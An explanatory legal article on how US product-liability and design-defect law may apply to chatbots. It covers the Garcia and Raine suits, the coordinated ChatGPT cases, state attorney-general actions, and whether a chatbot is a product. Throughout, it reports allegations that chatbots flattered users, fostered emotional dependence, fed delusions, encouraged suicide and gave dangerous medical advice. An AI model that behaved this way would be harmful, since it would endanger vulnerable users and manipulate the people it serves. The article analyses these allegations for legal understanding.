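# Design-defect law and the safety of conversational AI

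## How design-defect law works, and who is suing over chatbots

Design-defect law is the branch of US product liability law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a flaw in a product's design, even if the factory followed the design exactly. Judges developed the rules over the twentieth century, mostly in cases about physical goods such as cars, power tools and medicines. Since 2024, injured people and bereaved families have been asking courts to apply the same rules to chatbots. State governments are suing too, but they mainly claim that a chatbot company misled the public.

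A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that a company trains on large amounts of text and then trains further to respond to users in a certain way. Nobody at the company writes or approves each reply. Courts have only begun to decide whether rules developed for cars and power tools fit chatbots. Most of the suits are against OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and none of those described below is known to have reached a jury.

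### Strict liability and negligence

If an electric kettle scalds its owner, she can usually bring two kinds of claim against the manufacturer. The details depend on where she lives, because product liability is mostly state law.

One is negligence, which depends on how the company behaved. The owner has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that would have exposed the problem, and that this failure caused her burn. If the company took as much care as a sensible kettle maker would have, she loses, however dangerous the kettle was.

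The other is strict liability. She has to show that the kettle was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone was careless. The usual justification is that the manufacturer knows more about the product than the buyer does and can spread the cost of injuries across everyone who buys a kettle. If a kettle burns someone without being defective, the manufacturer owes nothing under strict liability.

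*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, says that most states accept strict liability claims and that some would call the resulting rules "highly punitive". Strict liability covers only products, so companies facing such a claim have good reason to argue that what they sell is not a product, as OpenAI has done.

### Three ways a product can be defective

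A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. For example, a worker leaves a screw out of one kettle, and the handle comes off when the kettle is full, but the rest of the production run is fine. This is the easiest kind of defect to prove, because the owner's lawyer can compare the bad kettle with the drawings or with a good one.

A kettle has a design defect when it is built as designed but the design itself is unsafe. For example, if the lid has no catch, every kettle of that model will spill boiling water when tipped far enough. Courts can't compare the kettle with a safe one of the same model, so they need a standard other than the manufacturer's own design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its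 risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account the cost of a safer design, such as a locking lid.

The last kind is failure to warn. Suppose the kettle has a locking lid and an insulated body that keeps the water scalding for an hour while the outside feels cold, and neither the box nor the leaflet mentions this. Even a design that passes either test can leave the manufacturer liable if a proper warning would have changed what the owner did.

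One burn can support several of these claims, and lawyers generally plead every one that fits the facts. They may also add a claim under consumer-protection law, because every state has statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. If the box promises a "spill-proof" kettle and the kettle spills, the promise may be unlawful even if a court would not call the lid defective. A state attorney general can bring such a case without first finding an injured customer, and can seek both money and a court order to stop the practice.

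### The stages of a civil case

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out her version of events and the legal claims she bases on it. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. To rule on it, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. The judge does not hear witnesses or weigh evidence at this stage.

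A plaintiff who survives the motion can proceed with her case but still has to prove it. The kettle's owner would have to establish that the lid had no catch, that this made the design defective, and that a better lid would have prevented her burn. These rulings are not findings against a company, though news reports often present them that way. They still matter as law because a judge may have to decide whether product liability covers a chatbot. But a trial judge's answer does not bind other courts, and the same judge can revisit it once there is evidence.

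The next stage is discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. This could be the most important stage in chatbot cases, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested its model. It is also expensive. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for people suing OpenAI estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would take depositions of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of records.

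After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment. The judge looks at the evidence and decides whether it leaves any real dispute of fact for a jury. If it does, the case goes to trial, where the plaintiff has to show that her account is more likely true than not, and the loser can appeal. The parties can also settle at any time. Most cases settled before trial leave no finding on whether the product was defective.

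### The first cases: Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company in October 2024, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. She alleged that her teenage son died by suicide because of his interactions with Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, and violation of Florida's deceptive and unfair trade practices statute, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

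In 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed part of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design features, and in July she declined to clear the way for an immediate appeal. She also kept the founders in the case and accepted that Garcia had sufficiently alleged Google's knowing assistance, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represented Garcia and so has an interest in reading the order broadly. The parties later settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. Courts and lawyers still cite the order often, though Conway wrote it on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true.

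Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in San Francisco Superior Court, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They plead strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair business practices under consumer-protection law. The design choices they challenge include the chatbot's memory for personal details and its tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI published a post the same day on safeguards it hoped to improve, including its blocking of harmful content and its links to emergency services.

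### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025. Their plaintiffs then asked for coordination, a procedure in which one judge manages related cases from several counties. The point is to avoid questioning the same witnesses repeatedly and getting contradictory rulings on the same motions. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case with its own facts, and the cases need not go to trial together. The petition covered these eight:

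| Case | County where filed | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | San Francisco | Death of a 16-year-old |
| Lacey | San Francisco | Death of a 17-year-old |
| Shamblin | Los Angeles | Death of a 23-year-old |
| Enneking | San Francisco | Death of an adult son |
| Fox | Los Angeles | Death of Joseph Ceccanti, the plaintiff's husband, aged 48 |
| Madden | Los Angeles | Delusions and suicidal thoughts in a surviving user |
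| Brooks | Los Angeles | Delusions in a surviving user |
| Irwin | San Francisco | Delusions and suicidal thoughts in a surviving user |

All eight plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for deaths or injuries in or after April 2025. Each pleads defective design and failure to warn, in both strict liability and negligence, and adds a claim for unfair business practices. None pleads a manufacturing defect, as one would expect, because they object to the model OpenAI gave everybody and not to a faulty copy of it. The Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Fox plaintiffs also rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute can itself count as carelessness. They allege that OpenAI violated California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also allege manslaughter. These are still civil claims for money, not criminal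 charges.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination and included four later suits (First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray), bringing the total to twelve. OpenAI had supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank had opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases, including any further argument over demurrers, until a permanent judge could take over.

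The proceeding, number 5431, had quickly grown to about two dozen suits by a hearing on 24 July, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. In early August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

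Three of the newer suits date from October 2026. Tech Justice Law's announcement (2026) described the death by suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. It also described psychosis in two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are recovering. The claims include invasion of privacy as well as product liability and negligence. The Habib family lives in Lebanon, and theirs is the first case in the group from the Middle East.

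The count stood at 33 on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The main claims are still strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. No ruling on a demurrer and no trial date had come to light by early December. As far as is publicly known, the court handling the country's largest group of chatbot cases has not yet decided whether their central legal theory is sound.

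### Harm to people other than the user

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court, and its case is among the original twelve. Soelberg's estate sued on 29 December 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation. Both estates plead strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

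OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state case was already under way. He refused on 13 April 2026, in a ruling about which court should hear the dispute, not who was right. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he thought that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that caused Soelberg's. A court could in principle reach different answers about the two deaths, even though they involved the same model and user.

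Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation, a case in Florida federal court, concerns harm to someone other than the chatbot's user. A woman is suing on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. National Law Review counts the case among the suits based on product liability theories. By late September 2026, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. No ruling on that motion has been found.

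The private suits involve medical advice as well as violence and mental illness. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT's health advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360 covers the case in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

### The states' consumer-protection suits

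Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County circuit court, accuses the company of deceiving Floridians about how safe and reliable ChatGPT is, under the same deceptive-practices statute that Garcia used. The state also asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance, an old type of claim about conduct that harms the community at large. The alleged harms include suicides, mass shootings, minors' dependence on the chatbot and the collection of their data. Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

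The state's lawyers call ChatGPT a product in some paragraphs and an online service in others. That would be risky in a strict liability case, but it makes little difference under a deceptive-trade statute, because a company can mislead people about a product or a service.

On 14 October 2026 eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts: Arizona in Maricopa County, Arkansas in Faulkner County, Idaho in Ada County, Iowa in Polk County, Kansas in Shawnee County, Montana in Lewis and Clark County, Nebraska in Buffalo County and West Virginia in Mason County. The suits share lawyers and long passages of text. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted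 or failed to discourage violence and suicide. A second charge is that the company used children's data without proper consent. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions.

The attorneys general cite design features of some OpenAI models, including flattery and the imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. On the deception charge, though, they use those features to show that OpenAI's assurances were false. A state could win on that charge without any court deciding that ChatGPT was defectively designed, so the families in San Francisco would still have to prove a design defect.

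## Whether a chatbot is a product

To win on strict liability, the families suing OpenAI must show that ChatGPT is a product. In most states, judges have decided what counts as a product, often with help from the Restatements. These are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement is not binding on its own, but state courts can adopt parts of it.

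Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, is the basis of strict liability in much of the United States. It doesn't define a product, though its commentary gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, including electricity, count if people distribute and use them in much the same way as physical goods. Services don't count, even when a business sells them.

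A chatbot is intangible, so a plaintiff has to argue that it is enough like a physical product to be treated as one. The commentary to section 19 notes that commercial law treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. ChatGPT has features of both, because millions of people use the same model but it writes a different reply for each of them.

### Why strict liability needs a product and negligence doesn't

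Strict liability is limited to products because of the problem it was meant to solve. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending the doctrine to social media, traces the doctrine to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court. Traynor first argued for strict liability in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, and won over his colleagues in 1963, in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products. Before then, people hurt by factory-made goods often couldn't sue the manufacturer for breach of contract, because they had bought from a shop. They also struggled to find the careless step in a long production process. A customer who hires a plumber has neither problem, so courts left services to negligence law.

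By that reasoning, ChatGPT looks more like a kettle than a plumber, because its users can't see how OpenAI trained it and no OpenAI employee attends to them personally. SCOCAblog stresses that social media companies have no direct relationship with their users. However, people who sign up for an online service usually accept the company's terms, which gives them a contract with the company that most kettle buyers never had with the manufacturer.

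Negligence raises a different question, whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. The companies in Garcia argued that they owed Megan Garcia's son no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Judge Conway found a possible duty because, under Florida law, people who create a foreseeable risk to others and are in a position to control it must take care. On Garcia's allegations, the companies had created such a risk by releasing the app. This reasoning would apply equally if the app were a service.

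Plaintiffs therefore plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a task to protect another person and does it carelessly. That claim suits a service at least as well as a product. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service, plaintiffs like Lines would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove that OpenAI was careless.

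### Books, charts, games and apps

Courts had to separate products from information long before chatbots. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people had become critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled for the publisher. The judges accepted that a book is a product as a physical object, but the readers' complaint was about the text rather than the paper or binding. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them.

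The same court had taken a different view of aeronautical charts. Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) arose from an airliner's crash on its approach to Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side, and the two drawings seemed to be on the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The figures printed on the chart were correct, but the court upheld a finding that its design was defective. Four years later, in Fluor v. Jeppesen, a California appeals court also treated a chart as a product, in a case where an aircraft had hit a hill that the chart left out.

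In Winter, the judges distinguished a chart from a mushroom guide by comparing the chart to a compass, which a pilot uses as a technical tool, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) gives less support to the chart cases and favors treating a wrong chart as a misrepresentation.

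As with the mushroom book, courts did not treat the content of violent entertainment as a product. In Watters v. TSR (1990), a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, and the court refused to apply strict liability to words and pictures. In Wilson v. Midway Games (2002), another mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and she lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. In James v. Meow Media (2002), the families of victims of a school shooting in Kentucky sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that the killer had used. The appeals court accepted that a cassette could be a product but said that the ideas on it were not.

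The most useful case for chatbot plaintiffs is Brookes v. Lyft (2022), in which a Florida trial judge held that the ride-hailing company's app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app's bad design had distracted the driver. The claim was about how the app worked, not about any idea or message in it.

Under these cases, a medium such as a book, cassette or app can be a product, but the ideas it carries generally can't. The charts are an exception, or perhaps a sign that courts will treat some information as an instrument when it works enough like one.

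### What Judge Conway decided in Garcia

In May 2025, Conway drew on most of these cases when she ruled on the motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service. Garcia called this an "all or nothing" approach and replied that an app could have some aspects of a service and many of a product.

Florida has adopted section 402A, so Conway had no definition of "product" to apply. In new situations, the state's supreme court considers the purpose of strict liability and decisions elsewhere. It had already used that method to extend strict liability to protect injured bystanders and to cover companies that lease out goods.

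She then set out the general rule that ideas, images, words and expressions aren't products, citing Wilson, Watters and James. For online platforms, she found conflicting rulings about social media. She discussed Brookes at greatest length. The judge in that case had distinguished a defect in the Lyft app from anything the app expressed. She also quoted a 2024 recommendation in a case against Grindr, a dating app. The judge who wrote it had focused on design choices, including the lack of age checks and a display that put the nearest users first. The recommendation was weak support because the parties ended the case before it took effect.

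Finally, Conway turned to Garcia's complaint and found allegations of both kinds in it:

| Garcia's objection | Type of allegation | Would fixing it change the chatbot's replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversations with the characters | Content | Yes |
| Characters' remarks about suicide | Content | Yes |
| No confirmation of users' ages | Design | No |
| No reporting mechanism | Design | No |
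| Characters with human mannerisms | Design | Yes |
| No way for users to exclude indecent content | Design | Yes |

She reasoned that even if the conversations themselves harmed the boy, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

That holding is narrower than some summaries suggest. Conway found that the complaint targeted both the chatbot's architecture and operation and the expressiveness of its messages, and she let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned design. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes her as finding that the claims targeted only the architecture and operation. She did answer the product question, though conditionally and without any evidence before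 her, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats it as still open after Garcia. The parties settled before she had to decide which of Garcia's claims would survive closer review.

Her reasoning for tracing the conversations back to the design also needs more support than she gave it. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, and Garcia's son was 14. Confirming his age would not have kept him off the version he used unless the company had also raised the age limit or given teenagers a different version.

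### Applying the distinction to a chatbot's own words

Conway did not ask the question in the table's last column, but it shows a problem with the line she drew. Character Technologies could have added an age check or a reporting button without changing any replies. The human mannerisms, however, are in the words of the replies. The passage of the complaint that Conway cited for them describes characters that stutter to show nervousness and write "Uhm" and "Heh", yet she treated the mannerisms as part of the design.

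In the older cases, design and expression were rarely hard to separate. The Lyft app had no message to separate from its design, and on social media the company designs the feed while other users write most of the posts. In a chatbot, one trained model both performs the product's functions and produces its words. If a court excludes everything that could count as expression, it may be left with the login page, the settings menu and a few other features that had little to do with the injury.

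Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks product liability should never cover anything intangible, calls the line "illusory" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and he regards an app's design as part of its developer's expression.

Goldman's first point proves less than he intends. Explaining what is wrong with a kettle's lid requires mentioning the water that spills, but the lid is still a separate thing that the manufacturer chose. A company can likewise make a design choice that affects every user of its chatbot, and a plaintiff can challenge that choice without treating each sentence as a defect. The Restatement (Third) also does not support excluding all intangibles, since it lists electricity among possible products. Goldman's argument is stronger where a design choice affects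 only the wording of replies. For example, a tendency to flatter users may come from training decisions that affect every user, but nobody could detect it without reading what the chatbot writes.

Much could depend on how a lawyer frames a claim, even when the accident is the same. Suppose someone photographs a wild mushroom, asks a chatbot whether it is edible, and is poisoned after the chatbot wrongly says yes. If the complaint is that the answer was false, the company can rely on Winter, because the encyclopedia's readers also received false information. The user's lawyer can reply that the chatbot was working as an identification tool, much as a pilot uses a chart. Or she can avoid that argument by blaming a design choice, such as letting the chatbot identify wild food without expressing any doubt. She could then rely on Garcia.

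Courts could also ask whether the reasons for the older rule apply to machine-written text. The judges in Winter wanted to protect people who share ideas, and no human author writes a chatbot's reply. But a company worried about strict liability might stop its chatbot from discussing some subjects, and users would lose information that an encyclopedia publisher could print without that risk. Conway avoided choosing between these concerns, partly because she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the app's output was speech. Her distinction works reasonably well for age checks and reporting tools, but much less well for flattery and other patterns in a chatbot's language.

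### The split in the social media cases

The closest existing case law comes from lawsuits over alleged harm from social media, in which trial courts have disagreed about whether a platform is a product. In Jacobs v. Meta (2023), a California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", but he considered the platform as a whole and did not decide whether its recommendation algorithm or news feed might be a product.

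Later that year, the federal court handling hundreds of social media addiction cases in Northern California asked whether each challenged feature of the platforms was comparable to tangible property or closer to ideas and free expression. It declined to decide whether a platform as a whole was a product. Conway cited this ruling and drew a similar distinction.

California's state courts have not settled on an approach. In Neville v. Snap, families alleged that Snapchat's design had helped dealers sell fentanyl to minors, who died. Snap said the app was a service. According to SCOCAblog, the judge called the choice between tangible product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims go forward because the existing definition predated anything like Snapchat. A federal court applying California law reached the opposite result for the same app with little discussion. Courts have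 also split over Uber's ride-hailing app. Two California courts treated it as mainly a transport service, while a federal court compared it to an appliance.

Both sides can draw on K.G.M. v. Meta, the case that went furthest. The plaintiffs argued that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were products because the companies marketed the same software to everyone. The judge dismissed all four product liability claims before trial. She thought that product liability law dated from a different era and that negligence was better suited to the new technology. She also doubted that the tests for a defective design could work when every user's experience was different.

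The negligence claims continued, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* says a jury applied "product liability logic" to algorithmic design. If it means this verdict, the description is loose, because the jurors considered the platforms' design but never had to decide whether a platform was a product. An appeal by the companies would not naturally raise that question either. Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general, which Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark, doesn't answer it, because a settlement sets no precedent.

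The K.G.M. judge's point about differing experiences would be a serious problem for chatbot plaintiffs, since no two long conversations with ChatGPT are alike. SCOCAblog argues, in the case of social media, that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and that a personalised feed likewise runs on the same software for everyone. The comparison works less well for a chatbot, because a hammer's owner decides what to build, whereas OpenAI's model composes the reply that the plaintiff blames. But that may strengthen the case for treating the chatbot as a product, since OpenAI controls the replies more than Meta controls other people's posts.

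SCOCAblog also argues that replacing human judgment with an automated system is typical of products, citing an AI medical app as an example. A human therapist adapts to each client but can't treat millions of people at once. ChatGPT also adapts, but through a single model that OpenAI can supply to everyone.

### OpenAI's position and the rulings since Garcia

In its filings in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, OpenAI calls the chatbot "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. The label has a practical basis, because users send messages to computers that OpenAI runs or rents and don't receive a copy of the model. OpenAI can also replace the model without users having to do anything. The proceeding's title, ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, doesn't count against OpenAI, because it describes the plaintiffs' claims and not a finding by the court.

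The plaintiffs answer that OpenAI supplies one design to an enormous market. In their memorandum asking for coordination, from the file of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they call ChatGPT a product throughout. They cite more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States, and note that all eight original cases concern the same version. They did not need to argue the point at length in a request for coordination.

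The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's lasting memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to continue a conversation and availability at any hour. Under Conway's approach, memory and constant availability look like parts of the app, because they would exist whatever ChatGPT wrote. Sycophancy and simulated empathy appear in the wording of the replies, so OpenAI has a stronger argument that they are expression. The plaintiffs can point out that Conway counted human mannerisms as design, but that Florida ruling doesn't bind a California judge.

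Classifying ChatGPT as a service could also create legal risk for OpenAI. In Nippon Life v. OpenAI, filed in Illinois federal court in March 2026, an insurance company is suing over someone's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer, with claims that include abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. Epstein Becker Green uses the case to show how a plaintiff might treat OpenAI as the provider of a professional service. If courts accept that view, OpenAI could avoid strict liability but still face arguments that it should meet the standards of a lawyer or a therapist.

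No later ruling on whether a chatbot is a product was known as of early December 2026. Montoya, a similar case in Colorado, could have produced one, but in January Character Technologies and the family told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The April ruling in the Lyons case did not address the question. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Joshi case could lead to a second ruling in Florida, although none of the arguments reported so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product.

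In San Francisco, Judge Schulman could follow the K.G.M. judge and limit the families to negligence claims, or follow the Neville judge and wait for evidence about how ChatGPT works. Neither ruling binds him. Fluor carries the authority of a California appeals court, but it concerned a printed chart that gave every pilot the same information.

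## What counts as the design of a chatbot

ChatGPT's replies vary from one user to the next, so a court judging its design has to find something that stays the same across conversations.

Some of the developer's choices stay the same from one conversation to the next. A design decision, as the term is used here, is a choice that changes how likely a chatbot is to give certain replies, or how people use it. Developers make these decisions at several stages. Some decisions control what a user reads much more directly than others, and some leave much better evidence.

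### The layers, from training data to release

Researchers begin by collecting and filtering a huge amount of text, then train a model to predict how it continues. The trained model can write like a patient counsellor or a cruel forum poster. Leaving a website out of the data makes some replies less likely, but the link between one document and one reply is usually too weak to trace.

Post-training then shapes how the model treats users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff first train the model on good answers written by people or other models, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.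 Staff choose the signals and how much each one counts, although nobody chooses the words of a later reply.

Some companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", and it affects users only to the extent that staff train and test models against it. Models depart from it because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the wrong thing, or never covers an unusual situation.

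The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company's software places before the user's first message. It can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. In about half, they added a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first. The failure rate on their safety criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. The prompt worked much better on some problems than others. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still responded badly to 52% of indirect signs of suicide risk.

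Classifiers are separate programs that score messages for signs of self-harm, violence or other trouble. A score has no effect unless the company connects it to an action, such as blocking a reply or alerting a human reviewer. The company also builds product features around the model, such as memory, voice, personas and age checks. Someone then has to decide that the whole system is ready for the public.

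| Layer | Who usually decides | Record it leaves | Control over a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Research staff | Lists of sources, filtering rules | Weak and hard to trace |
| Post-training | Research staff, using ratings from experts and users | Reward signals, their weights, test results | Strong over general tendencies, weak over exact wording |
| Behaviour specification | Staff from several departments | Dated versions, internal comments | Indirect, through training and testing |
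| System prompt | Model and product staff | The text of each version | Direct, though the model may not follow it |
| Classifiers | Safety and policy staff | Scores, thresholds, logs of action taken | Direct if a score triggers a block, none if the software only logs it |
| Product features | Product managers | Default settings, launch plans | Varies: memory adds personal details to what the model receives, while an age check may only change who can use it |
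| Release | Executives and launch reviewers | Test reports, approvals, emails | None over wording, but it determines which version people get |

Before discovery, a family usually has only the saved conversations and whatever the company has published, so an early complaint is likely to rely heavily on a public document such as the Model Spec.

### The choices the Raines challenge

In their original complaint against OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine called their son Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) adds a history of OpenAI's written rules on self-harm. The Raines challenge design choices at almost every layer above the training data. OpenAI disputes that its design caused Adam's death.

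Memory is the easiest feature to classify as design, because OpenAI built it and turned it on by default. Adam left it on. The Raines allege that ChatGPT used stored details about his beliefs and tastes to become his confidant. ChatGPT had also stored his age, 16, so the lack of an age check mattered less in his case than what OpenAI did with information it already had.

The human-like language, the flattery and the offers to keep talking come mainly from post-training. The Raines allege that OpenAI engineered these features to prolong conversations, but a pattern in the replies doesn't prove what the company rewarded in training. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about an update that OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025, after Adam's death on 11 April, so it doesn't describe the version he used. However,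 OpenAI has said that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

The allegations about classifiers are more concrete. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or notified his parents. If that is right, a court can examine OpenAI's rule for handling high scores, which is much easier to examine than a trained model because people wrote it. But the same software gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded. A safeguard that checked one message at a time would have missed that photograph, though not the many earlier warnings.

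The Raines contrast this with copyright, where they say ChatGPT refuses a request and stops the conversation. But in the examples they quote, each time ChatGPT declines only a single request, and one refusal, for an image that broke OpenAI's content policy, ends with an offer of other help. The comparison supports an argument that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss methods with Adam more strongly than it supports the claim that OpenAI had a working tool for ending conversations and left it switched off.

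### OpenAI's written rules on self-harm

The amended complaint relies heavily on three documents. Guidelines from July 2022 called for refusing requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published the first Model Spec, which called for ChatGPT to let distressed users feel heard and "not change or quit the conversation". A revision on 12 February 2025 left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

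The Raines allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard twice to keep users engaged. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision". A design-defect claim doesn't depend on motive, but proof of intent could help the family win punitive damages. OpenAI gave other reasons for the February revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), including customisation and intellectual freedom.

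The documents support only part of the Raines' account. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every conversation about suicide. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 still has a rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", although *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the family's case, claims that the February revision downgraded this ban to a call for care. The spec's example for the rule is a refusal to describe suicide methods. Users can't override the rule, and it outranks the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation", which is only a default.

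A chatbot that has to refuse dangerous requests but is not allowed to leave the conversation will face the same request again and again, so any weakness in its refusals is more likely to be exposed.

It is also unclear how much these documents affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) called the May text a first draft, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that OpenAI had not yet implemented it in that form. The draft probably had little effect on the version of GPT-4o released five days later, unless it described what staff were already doing. The Raines point out that the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 17% in April. That rise fits their theory about the February revision, but it would also fit if Adam's condition was getting worse. OpenAI's training records would be better evidence of the documents' effect.

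### The shortened testing of GPT-4o

The Raines also challenge the decision to release GPT-4o. They allege that Sam Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

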